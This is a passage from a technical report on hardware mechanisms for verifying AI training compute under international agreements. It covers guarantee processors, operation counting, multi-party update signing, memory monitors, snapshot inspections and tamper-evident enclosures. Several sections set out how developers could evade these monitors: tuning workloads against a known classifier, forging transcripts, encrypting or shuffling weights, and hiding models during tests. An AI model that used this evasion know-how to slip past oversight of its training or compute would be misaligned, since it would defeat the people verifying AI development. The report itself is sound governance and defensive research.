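Even when a guarantee processor observes all the traffic, someone or something must still determine whether the workload obeys the rule. The simplest method is for the processor to keep a log and for human auditors to judge it. The processor could store hashes of occasional memory snapshots, as in Shavit's design, and the developer would later have to account for them. Human auditing exposes trade secrets and takes a lot of skilled engineers' time. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay, when the secrets have lost some value.

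The guarantee processor could classify workloads automatically, without showing the logs to anyone. It would look for patterns in power use, memory use and communication that usually indicate training. The classifier will make mistakes, and an honest developer who triggers a false alarm may not want to reveal the real workload, but might be able to reproduce the alarm with a harmless one. A developer with a copy of the classifier could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed.

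Keeping the classifier secret would make evasion harder, but parties to a treaty would reasonably want to read the rules used to judge their compliance. Storing the logs and re-examining them later with improved classifiers may be a better deterrent, because a developer that cares about getting caught would also have to evade methods that don't exist yet. This would do little to deter a developer that plans to break the agreement openly.

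Checking a declared compute graph would give more exact evidence. A compute graph lists the operations in a workload and the data that pass between them. The developer declares the whole graph before the job or adds each operation as the job runs. Declaring the graph in advance works for simple inference, but in some models the data determine which part of the network runs next, so the guarantee processor would need a declaration that is updated during the job.

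The guarantee processor could then recompute random portions of the accelerator's work. An accelerator performs about 1.1 trillion operations to multiply two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each. The guarantee processor can recompute one of the 67 million numbers in the result with about 16,000 operations. If the accelerator had performed some other calculation, almost every number would be wrong, and a single check would probably expose it. If only 1% were wrong, detecting it would take about 300 random checks, as in the earlier sampling example.

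These checks take little computation, but they work only if the processor reads the true inputs and outputs. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for an attacker to construct a consistent false graph if they could fake memory readings but not network traffic. Recomputation also cannot reveal an operation that the developer left off the list. The verifier would again have to look for such omissions by comparing the declared work with the time and power that the accelerator used.

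Another difficulty is that the graph grows quickly in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs) a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add a gigabyte to the graph every second, and a cluster of a million would add ten gigabytes, which is too fast for one solid-state drive to record. At a thousand kernels a second, the graph would grow a hundred times faster. The guarantee processors would therefore have to divide the analysis among themselves or keep only a summary suited to the rule.

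Developers could avoid some of this work by accepting a programming framework that cannot express certain forbidden workloads. This would make the checks simpler and false alarms rarer, but researchers would have less freedom in how they write their programs.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

The guarantee processors can enforce a limit on the size of a training run using a compact summary, because they need only the number of operations. Ordinary accounts of that number could be false, since a developer might claim that a data centre spends 20% of its computing on training and 80% on inference when the whole site is training one model, or describe successive stages of one run as unrelated projects. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose counting every operation that could have contributed to a piece of data, wherever it took place.

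Each accelerator begins by switching off and on again, which clears any stored data. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero. From then on, the interlock keeps a log with a separate count for each accelerator whose work might have influenced the data it holds. When it sends data, it puts the whole log in front. The receiving interlock compares that log M with its own log L and, for each source s, keeps the larger number:

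L(s) = max( L(s), M(s) ).

The total for the data is the sum of all the entries in L.

Separate entries are necessary because data often return to an accelerator that has already worked on them. Suppose A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A. With one running total per device, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. The true total is 3,000, because A's original work is already in B's figure. With separate entries, the logs develop as follows:

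| Event | A's log | B's log | Total for A's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |

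Taking the maximum is safe because each accelerator's count only goes up, so the larger of two counts for the same accelerator includes the smaller. With running totals, the maximum would miss some of the work. If A and C independently performed 2,000 and 1,000 operations and then combined their results, the larger total would be 2,000, although together they had performed 3,000.

The log is small. Each source needs a 16-byte ID, a 12-byte count and one bit for its type. Twelve bytes can hold a count nearly 8,000 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. A log with a million sources would take about 30 MB, which a network card that handles 100 GB/s could send in 0.3 milliseconds. Sending the full log a hundred times a second would use 3% of the card's capacity, so a very large cluster might need intermediate devices to summarise groups of accelerators.

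An accelerator may keep computing while it sends its output, so the log at the start of the transmission could be out of date by the end. The interlock can add an allowance for this extra computation and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. The allowance does not accumulate as data pass from device to device, because each recipient takes a maximum rather than a sum.

A developer could also try to hide earlier work in data from outside the cluster. It might save a half-trained model, present the file as ordinary training data, and restart the count from zero. The interlock would record the hash and size of all outside data, and an auditor would have to confirm that people had produced the data. Alternatively, the interlock could admit outside data only after a delay. For example, the developer could publish the data's hash on a public blockchain, and the interlock would accept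 the data once the hash was old enough.

If each device stops at 10^26 operations and outside data have to wait three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, with nine waits between them. That would take 27 months plus computing time. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months. The larger run would still be possible, but inspectors would have much longer to notice it.

Clusters that split a training run and work at the same time must exchange data more often, so even a delay of a few seconds might slow the run considerably. Newer training methods need less communication, which makes such delays a weaker safeguard. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

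The method also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. The interlock could get this count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions or the power supply, but none of these is fully reliable. The total may also be too high because it includes earlier unrelated jobs from the same session. It may be too low if accelerators do useful work whose results they never pass on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. An agreement would need some margin around its limit.

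### Who can change the rules

Guarantee processors will need updates as engineers find flaws and developers invent new ways to train models. On an ordinary device, the manufacturer signs each update. Using the same arrangement for guarantee processors would do little to ease the fears of hidden controls that China's regulator raised over the H20.

Petrie and Aarne propose that an update should need signatures from k of n authorised parties. Each guarantee processor stores the n public keys. When an update arrives, the processor hashes the file, checks the signatures, and installs the update only if at least k different parties have signed. If five governments set k at three, no government could change the rules alone, and any three could block a change by refusing to sign. In general, n − k + 1 parties can block an update. Requiring all five signatures would protect each government from rules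 it opposes, but would also let any one of them delay an urgent security fix.

Different changes could have different voting thresholds. A simple majority might adjust a limit within an agreed range, while a new version of the whole system would need more votes. An update that changes who votes or how many votes are necessary should probably have the highest threshold, since a narrow majority could otherwise use it to exclude the minority.

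If the devices only produce certificates, owners can decide when to update, because each certificate names the rules it covers. If the devices also enforce rules, they need a way to require updates, since an owner could otherwise avoid a stricter rule by not updating. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor stop the accelerator unless the processor regularly receives a signed licence naming the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would speed up changes but create more work for operators. Chips without an internet connection could receive their licences through a one-way link that lets no data out.

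Expiring licences also let governments shut chips down by refusing to renew them, whereas refusing to approve an update only leaves the old rules in place. In the example with five governments, any three could disable the other two countries' accelerators. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size, that nobody can revoke. But a flaw in those rules would be permanent unless owners agreed to repair it.

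Ansari describes a different licensing design by Petrie that needs no central guarantee processor. It spreads thousands of licence-checking blocks across the accelerator's die. Each block controls a piece of essential logic and keeps a usage allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the block causes errors until it receives a new licence with a valid signature. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%.

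An attacker would have to defeat many of these blocks, whereas a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. But the blocks are spread over the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. They also limit use without checking what a workload does, so they are better suited to enforcing an export licence than a rule against training.

### Whether rivals could trust the processor

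Both the verifier and the owner have to trust a guarantee processor. The verifier may worry that the owner's allies weakened it so that it would approve forbidden work, and the owner may worry that the verifier's allies hid a back door in it to steal a model or stop the chips.

Publishing the design would let both sides search it for flaws. Petrie and Aarne suggest building on open roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Engineers would have to add logic for evaluating workloads and a connection to the accelerator's data, and experts would then need to audit both. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete open design would take 10 to 40 person-years.

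Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips to check that the factory followed the published design. This should reassure the verifier, because hiding a large training run would require many altered chips, and a modest number of scans would probably find one. The owner has more reason to worry, since a back door in one chip might be enough to leak a valuable model. Petrie and colleagues would therefore let nothing leave the guarantee processor without the owner's permission and review, and they want the system to work without an outside connection.

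Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, offer another way to make tampering difficult. Their regular structure should make irregularities easier to find. The user can also choose among several equivalent configurations, so the factory cannot easily predict where to plant a harmful change. Inspectors would still have to trust the fixed parts of the chip, including the part that loads the configuration. They would also have to confirm that the owner had loaded the published configuration.

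The parties could also use several processors from different manufacturers, for example one each from an American, a Chinese and a Brazilian company, and run the same instructions on all of them in step. If one of the three gave a different answer, the other two could outvote it, so a back door in one processor could not change the verdict. But all three might share a flaw in the published code, and the circuit that compares their answers would need its own audit. Voting also does not stop a compromised processor from leaking the data it reads, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one such processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

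The most convincing arrangement would probably combine an open design, processors from rival manufacturers and random scans. An attacker would then have to corrupt more than one supplier and leave nothing the scans could find. Three small processors would cost more than one, but they should still be cheap compared with an accelerator. Persuading rival governments to agree on the factories, inspectors and test methods may be harder.

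### Prototypes, funding and the 2027 goal

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and would not meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype could take detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. It measured from outside the accelerator, so it was much simpler than an interlock on the accelerator's data path.

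Most of the known support has come from philanthropists and the British government. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the three flexHEG reports of 2025. In one of them, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for research on the idea, funded by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of projects, including prototypes.

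A complete system would need a larger effort. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme of $10 million to $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy processor, accurate compute graphs and automatic rule checks. Their estimates for these four projects total about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose spending about $30 million over three years. They argue that industry alone lacks the incentive and the mix of skills to develop the technology in time. Their programme would produce a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting, which companies would then have to turn into a product.

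Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030. The chips in them might still be running when a treaty became urgent. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari evidently did not count the power-measuring device as a prototype of the full design.

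Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely. Even if Ammann and Dalrymple's programme had started at the beginning of 2026, it would not deliver its prototype until the end of 2028. Accelerators installed before a product is ready would need guarantee processors added later, most plausibly through their network cards.

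## Monitoring through the chip's memory

A guarantee processor in a network card would capture little about work that stays inside one rack. Monitoring the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reveal more, because nearly everything in a training run passes through it, including the weights, the gradients (the corrections computed at each training step) and the optimiser state (running averages that set the size of each correction). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* reports that all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A monitor built into the memory might therefore work with many brands of accelerator and require changes at only a few factories.

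### How a memory stack is built

Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes an HBM stack as several layers of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, on top of a base die that handles communication outside the stack. Tiny solder bumps connect the base die to an interposer, a flat piece of silicon with wiring to the processor. In Nvidia's B100, the stacks line two edges of the processor dies. All data travelling between the DRAM and the processor pass through the base die, so it is an obvious place for a monitor.

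Memory makers used to build the base die with much the same process as the DRAM above it, a process better suited to storage than computation. For HBM4, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, SK hynix and Samsung have moved to the logic processes used for processors, which leave more room for extra circuits. Customers also want base dies tailored to their own chips. EE Times' *HBM Innovation Outpaces Standards Development* (2025) calls customisation essential because the standards can't keep up with Nvidia's new GPUs.

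A customised base die has room for a verifier's monitor, but if every accelerator company orders its own die, one monitor design may no longer fit them all. The verifier might also end up relying on a base die designed by the company whose accelerator it distrusts.

### Four designs

The quickest design would use direct memory access (DMA), which lets one device read another's memory without involving the programs running there. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM this way over PCIe, and that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty. A monitor could plug into an empty slot. But the owner might falsify the monitor's readings, and Nvidia's confidential mode blocks the monitor's access to the memory.

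Petrie and Aarne also consider modified HBM, whose base die could include logic that takes snapshots of the memory or recomputes a small share of the accelerator's work to check that the processor did it correctly. They expect this logic to be simpler than most of the accelerator's other components and easier to transfer between brands. But the memory maker would have to design and build it, so the verifier would need to trust that company.

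In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes placing separate open-source chiplets (small chips that share a package with others) underneath the HBM stacks. They would observe the traffic between memory and processor, and could attest to memory snapshots, to the instructions the GPU received, or to random checks of the declared work. The verifier would not have to trust the processor die, and the memory above the chiplets would make them hard for an intruder to reach. However, accelerators usually spread neighbouring data across several stacks for speed, so the chiplets would have to combine their observations to reconstruct a model.

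The remaining design would adapt memory that can already compute. Processing-in-memory parts put small processors among the memory cells to avoid moving data. Wittig (2026), in *Processor Memory Integration*, a talk from AMD's research arm, says this cuts the energy used for memory access by more than 85%. Petrie and Aarne suggest using such processors as monitors if HBM makers add them. However, Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow (2026), in *Memclave*, point out that the host computer controls commercial processing-in-memory parts, so a compromised host can interfere with their code and data. In verification, the host belongs to the prover, who could therefore tamper with the monitor. *Memclave* proposes a protected enclave inside the memory, but it is designed to keep cloud customers' data private, not to check compliance.

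| Design | Proposed for verification by | State of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Reading over PCIe | Petrie and Aarne | Nvidia supports the reads; no known monitor uses them |
| Logic in the base die | Petrie and Aarne | Suitable base dies exist, without a monitor |
| Chiplet under the stacks | Petrie | A proposal, with no known prototype |
| Compute-in-memory parts | Petrie and Aarne | Parts exist for other purposes, usually under the host's control |

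Companies already sell monitors that check the health of HBM. proteanTecs' *Using In-Chip Monitoring and Deep Data Analytics for High Bandwidth Memory* describes one that helps engineers test the connections in HBM3 and find faults. It measures whether signals arrive reliably, so it would give the same healthy reading for an approved model and a forbidden one. The product shows that engineers can fit measuring circuits around HBM, but not that such circuits could recognise a training run.

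### Shavit's snapshots

The most detailed plan for using memory as evidence is Shavit's, which relies on firmware in the accelerator and needs no new chiplet. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware interrupts the chip's work and freezes it briefly.
2. The firmware copies the model weights in memory to the host CPU, and the owner stores the copy.
3. It hashes the same weights and saves the hash on the chip, where only the firmware can write. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming.
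4. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
6. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching weights and transcript. The two sides then rerun short segments of the training in a computing cluster that both trust.

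The chip's memory has to be sampled at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a sample. Each chip holds only part of a large model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers, whose values depend on the data and settings of the whole run. A harmless run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers.

The last step is the weakest. Small variations in the hardware make two runs of the same training diverge, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. Researchers have forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of this check, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. Having the owner commit to the data and settings before training would help, because nobody could know at that point which weights a snapshot would capture. This doesn't suit reinforcement learning, which generates much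 of its data during the run.

Shavit adjusts the sampling formula because inspecting a guilty chip is useful only if the chip saved a snapshot during the forbidden run. If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average, at random, the probability that it saves at least one in T days is

1 − e^(−fT).

If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in a 30-day period is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If 1% of the chips took part in the run for the whole period, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 315 inspections, compared with 300 if every participating chip were certain to have a snapshot. With one snapshot every hundred days, it would require about 1,150.

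The number of inspections also depends heavily on the size of the training run. The table gives Shavit's figures for a fleet of 100,000 H100s, with a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022, and the last two rows are projections for larger models trained with the same recipe.

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year |
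|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla recipe, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| Chinchilla recipe, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 |

For a fleet of 10,000 H100s, the same formula gives about 75 inspections a year to detect runs of 10^25 operations. Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the chosen size, since a snapshot from the first half would look like part of a permitted run. Shavit also estimated that detecting runs of about 10^25 operations worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI now estimates would require about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest organisation.

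Two problems remain on the chip itself. First, different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to find them. Shavit suggests saving the compiled program with the snapshot, so that the verifier can later work out where the program put the weights. Second, accelerators also run work that has no weights to save, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish it from training. Until there is a way, some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would not cover them.

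### Why an outside snapshot needs a pause

Shavit's firmware freezes the chip because memory changes much faster than an outside device can copy it. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM. PCIe's 128 GB/s counts both directions together, so a device can read at about 64 GB/s, and a full copy takes

80 ÷ 64 = 1.25 seconds.

At about 3,000 GB/s, the memory could move 3,750 GB in that time, enough to rewrite its entire contents about 47 times. If the chip kept working, the copy would mix data from many moments and might not match any actual state of the model. A dishonest owner could also keep a hidden model out of the copy by moving it while the device was reading.

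The amount of memory cancels out of this calculation, so only the ratio of the two speeds matters, and that ratio is growing. A Rubin GPU could rewrite its memory 110 times in the time it takes to copy it through the network card. *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* (Cox, 2026) reports a controller design for the coming, faster HBM4E memory that would give an accelerator with eight stacks more than 32 TB/s. With the same network card, the ratio would exceed 160.

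One chip loses almost nothing by pausing for 1.25 seconds every ten days, but chips that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest. In a run on 2,048 chips, about 205 would pause on an average day. If all the others waited each time, the run would lose 256 seconds, or 0.3% of the day. On 100,000 chips, the loss would be nearly three and a half hours, or 14%. Pausing all the chips at once would avoid the repeated waiting but would need a central signal, and Shavit warns that an owner might swap the weights before passing the signal on.

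A monitor inside the package could read the memory at full speed. Copying or hashing 80 GB at 3 TB/s would take about 27 milliseconds, so the run on 100,000 chips would lose about 0.3% of the day instead of 14%. But the monitor would need fast, fairly large circuits to hash that much data, and no published design shows that they would fit inside the package.

Snapshots also take up space. If the owner kept them for three months, each chip would accumulate about nine, totaling up to 720 GB, and a fleet of 10,000 chips would need up to 7.2 petabytes. Saving only the weights would reduce the total. The owner can delete the full copies once the inspectors have had a chance to request them, so storage is a smaller obstacle than the pauses.

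### Telling training from inference

Since only training keeps changing the weights, a monitor could hash them twice, a few minutes apart, and compare the results. If the hashes matched each other and the entry for an approved model, the chip was probably serving that model. If either check failed, the owner would have to explain why.

Training also takes more memory than inference. Inference with 16-bit weights takes two bytes per parameter, while a common training recipe takes about 16, because it also stores gradients, optimiser state and a more precise copy of the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB for inference and 1,120 GB for training, plus working data. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB, so it could serve the model but could not train it this way without more servers.

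A monitor may need only the pattern of reads and writes. A processor running inference reads the weights repeatedly but rarely writes to them, so a monitor could count writes to that part of memory without examining the weights, which would suit an owner who wants to keep them secret.

These signs have exceptions. A company might train a small add-on with 1% as many parameters as the model, leaving the original weights and their hash unchanged. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and updating the weights. A legitimate operator also changes the weights whenever it loads a new version of a model. The monitor would therefore have to examine more than the main weights and compare what it found with the declared work.

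The evidence for monitoring other signals is more developed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites work by Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured electric current to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on model families that were not in their classifier's training data. It also cites Rahman and Tajdari, who reached 98% with telemetry from nine types of GPU. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test using the contents of HBM. Memory could in principle reveal more than these signals, since it can identify a particular model, but this claim so far rests on how the hardware works rather than on experiments.

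### Querying and filling the memory

A verifier can also test memory without copying it, by sending surprise requests that the chip can answer in time only if the declared weights are already in HBM. Gloria Z suggests using these residency challenges to detect unreported work or a swapped model.

Suppose the verifier chooses 8 GB of the weights at random and asks for a hash of them combined with a new random number. At 3 TB/s, the chip can read them from HBM in about 2.7 milliseconds. If the weights are in the host's memory, transferring them over PCIe takes about 125 milliseconds. The verifier could notice this difference even over a network with a 10-millisecond delay. To check the hash, the verifier would also need the same weights in a trusted cluster.

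The challenge shows that the declared model is present, but another model might be there too. If the declared weights fill 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB, 20 GB remain. To rule out a hidden model, the verifier could fill this space with random data and then ask the chip for pieces of it. If the chip could quickly recreate the data from a short formula, it could delete the data and use the space for another model, so the data must not allow this.

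Sending 20 GB of random data to the chip takes about 0.3 seconds, which is also long enough to move a hidden model of that size to the host's memory. If the model returned after each test, the hidden work would lose well under a minute a day even with hourly tests, so occasional filling looks like weak evidence that there is no hidden work. The verifier could instead leave the random data in place and query it at unpredictable times. But an honest inference server needs its spare memory for the text its users are working on, so keeping that memory filled would reduce the number of users it can serve.

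*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers related measurements. It cites research on proof-of-work puzzles, which require a computer to prove it has done work, and on software that attests to what a GPU is running. A trial convincing enough for a treaty would have a team try to hide a second model on a large accelerator running a real customer workload.

### Hiding work from the monitor

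An owner could hide the weights from the monitor by encrypting them before writing them to memory, or by rearranging them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything in software would take about 11% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Rearranging the weights could take much less. A verifier wouldn't have to decode the data, though, because Shavit's scheme requires the owner to explain every snapshot, and data that matched no declared run would be suspicious.

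Encryption by the accelerator itself would be a bigger problem for monitoring. If manufacturers encrypt the memory of future GPUs to protect customers, a monitor in the base die will receive only ciphertext unless the processor shares its keys. The pattern of memory accesses would still be visible and might reveal that a model was being trained, but not which one.

Some work never reaches HBM because the processor has its own memory. An H100's largest on-die cache holds 50 MB, so storing a 140 GB model in such caches would take 2,800 chips, a very inefficient way to hide a large model on ordinary GPUs. Other designs make it easier. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 GB of on-die memory. Tom's Hardware's *New 3D-stacked memory tech seeks to dethrone HBM in AI inference* reports that the start-up d-Matrix is developing compute-in-memory chips that it hopes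 will outpace HBM at inference. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-chiplet architectures* reports that researchers from Nvidia, Samsung and several universities have proposed replacing some GPU dies with memory stacks that compute. In such a machine, much of the data might never cross the connection that Petrie's chiplet is meant to observe.

### Heat, delay and secrets

Extra logic under a memory stack produces heat, and hot DRAM needs refreshing more often, which leaves less time for useful work. A monitor could limit the heat by examining only a sample of the traffic. One per cent of the traffic in Rubin's memory is 220 GB/s, about as much as its network card carries. A monitor that only listens to the signals should add very little delay, whereas a chiplet that receives and retransmits them would slow every memory access.

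*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) provides the nearest available measurement, though for a different problem. It tested a scheme that protects chiplets on an interposer from malicious neighbours and found an overhead of up to about 4%, which fell as workloads grew. This suggests that security checks between chiplets can have low overhead, but it doesn't establish the overhead of a monitor on an accelerator's memory. An accelerator company that already loses several per cent of performance to confidential computing would want that figure before agreeing to a monitor.

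Owners may care more about secrecy, because a monitor in HBM could read every weight and every customer's prompt, and a back door in it could leak a whole model. Shavit's scheme limits ordinary disclosure by leaving the copies with the owner and giving inspectors only hashes until the two sides open the data in a trusted cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Hashing doesn't protect against a back door in the monitor itself, so the owner would need the same safeguards as with a guarantee processor.

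### Three memory makers

HBM is attractive to a verifier because only a few companies supply it, but any of them could block this approach by refusing to add a monitor. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can sell all the memory they make without one. The Chinese government might also distrust a monitor made by companies in the United States and South Korea, a US ally. Chinese firms are developing their own HBM, which would need the same monitor and factory supervision.

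Outside experts could at least check the finished parts. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a physical analysis of Micron's memory from one of Nvidia's current servers that did not rely on the manufacturer's account. Inspectors could similarly extend the random scans proposed for guarantee processors to base dies. Such an examination destroys the part, and confirming that every circuit matches the published design would take much more detailed work than finding out how a package is assembled.

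The schedule is also discouraging. The forum post *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that changing a die takes more than two years, and that the earliest Nvidia processor with such a change would be Feynman in 2028, even if engineers already knew what to build. It also describes the memory supply as very constrained and inflexible. A new base die might not require redesigning the processor, but the memory makers would still have to develop and test it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with any kind of built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to displace the others in frontier AI development. In the meantime, a verifier would have to rely on firmware snapshots or reads over PCIe, because nobody has a practical way to replace the base die in a finished accelerator.

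## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

Attestation, guarantee processors and memory monitors all lose their value if the prover can open the machine and rewire it. The prover normally keeps its accelerators in its own building for years, so each of these methods needs physical protection. A secure enclosure is a casing or guarded boundary that makes the hardware hard to reach, shows that somebody has reached it, or disables it if they do. An enclosure around the whole server would also help keep out the small devices researchers have used to break several TEEs.

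### What the terms promise

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tamper protection by what an attacker can still achieve. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some attackers to break into, but not all. A tamper-evident device doesn't keep attackers out, but it lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone got in. A tamper-responsive device detects the intrusion and acts on it, for example by erasing its keys. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives bank safes as an example of resistance and seals as an example of evidence. A single enclosure can combine all three properties.

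"Tamper-proof" is a stronger claim than any of these. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, and Harack and colleagues call such hardware theoretical. To show that an enclosure met this definition, a tester would have to know everything a rival state's laboratories can do, including their secret methods, because a failed attack shows only that one team could not get in. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably get into the best current enclosures, and find the cost per device difficult to estimate. Petrie and colleagues nevertheless call the flexHEG enclosure tamper-proof, which makes sense only as a design goal.

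A verifier learns more from the cost of attacking each device than from the enclosure's label. If an attack costs $100,000 per accelerator, a thief who wants one valuable model would find it worth paying, because opening one accelerator is enough. A developer hiding a training run as large as DeepSeek's would have to open 2,048 accelerators, at a cost of about $205 million, and employ enough people to do the work, all of whom would have to keep it secret.

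Tamper evidence can be enough against a covert adversary, while an overt one calls for a tamper-responsive device. But a covert adversary can suddenly become overt, for instance by leaving a treaty, and by then the enclosures will have been in place for years.

### Seals, cameras and conductive meshes

The simplest protection uses a material that nobody can restore after disturbing it, such as a seal across a lid or a coating over a circuit board. Cameras, which most data centres already have, also record who approached the machine. Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the hardware with overlapping sensors that would register tampering but could not reveal what the chips were computing. Electromagnetic and acoustic sensors need more care, because their recordings might reveal something about the workload.

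A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. For continuous protection, engineers wrap the device in a mesh of fine conductive tracks and monitor its electrical properties. A drill that cuts a track interrupts the current, so the resistance jumps. A tool that pushes tracks aside without cutting them can still change the capacitance, which depends on the distance between conductors. A thin enough probe might pass through the gap between tracks without causing a measurable change.

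Attackers may also try to disable the sensing circuit before they touch the wall. Petrie and Aarne therefore list further sensors for radiation, laser light, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast it changes. All of these need power. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure to cover reboots, shipping and storage, possibly with a larger one outside that staff could replace. If somebody removed the outer battery and did not replace it within the time allowed for maintenance, the inner one would trigger the response.

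Meshes are also expensive to make and hard to repair. Staat and colleagues write that manufacturing IBM's security modules takes several intricate steps and intensive quality control, and that a mesh cannot be resealed once opened. Little is publicly known about how well commercial meshes detect attacks, because manufacturers tend to keep their designs secret.

### A wall that supplies the key

A PUF enclosure needs no battery to protect its secrets while the device is off. Immler and colleagues proposed one in 2018, and O'Gara and colleagues explain the principle. No two walls come out of the factory exactly alike, and a circuit inside can measure the differences. Suppose the wall contains a conductive mesh:

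1. At the factory, the circuit measures the mesh, turns the measurements into a key and encrypts the device's secrets with it. The device does not store the key.
2. Each time the device starts, the circuit measures the mesh again and recomputes the key.
3. If the wall is intact, the key is the same and the secrets become readable. The circuit then monitors the mesh and erases the key if anything disturbs it.
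4. If somebody drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements have changed, the circuit computes a different key, and the secrets stay unreadable.

This design could save an inspector many visits. If the signing key is among the secrets, the device can sign an attestation only while the wall keeps its original properties, so every valid attestation is evidence that the enclosure is intact. The PUFs already in some chips don't offer this, because they protect a key but not the hardware around it.

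Petrie and Aarne point out that computing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running device still needs active sensing. They also note that the key has to pass through wires and registers when the device uses it, and an attacker who could read those would not need to reproduce the wall. Designers could place the wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF.

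Losing the key also does not necessarily stop the accelerator from computing. It would do so only if the manufacturer had encrypted something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Even then, an overt adversary could revive every chip it had opened with one unencrypted copy of that firmware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The PUF enclosure therefore looks much better suited to protecting evidence than to preventing use.

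### Detecting a needle by radio

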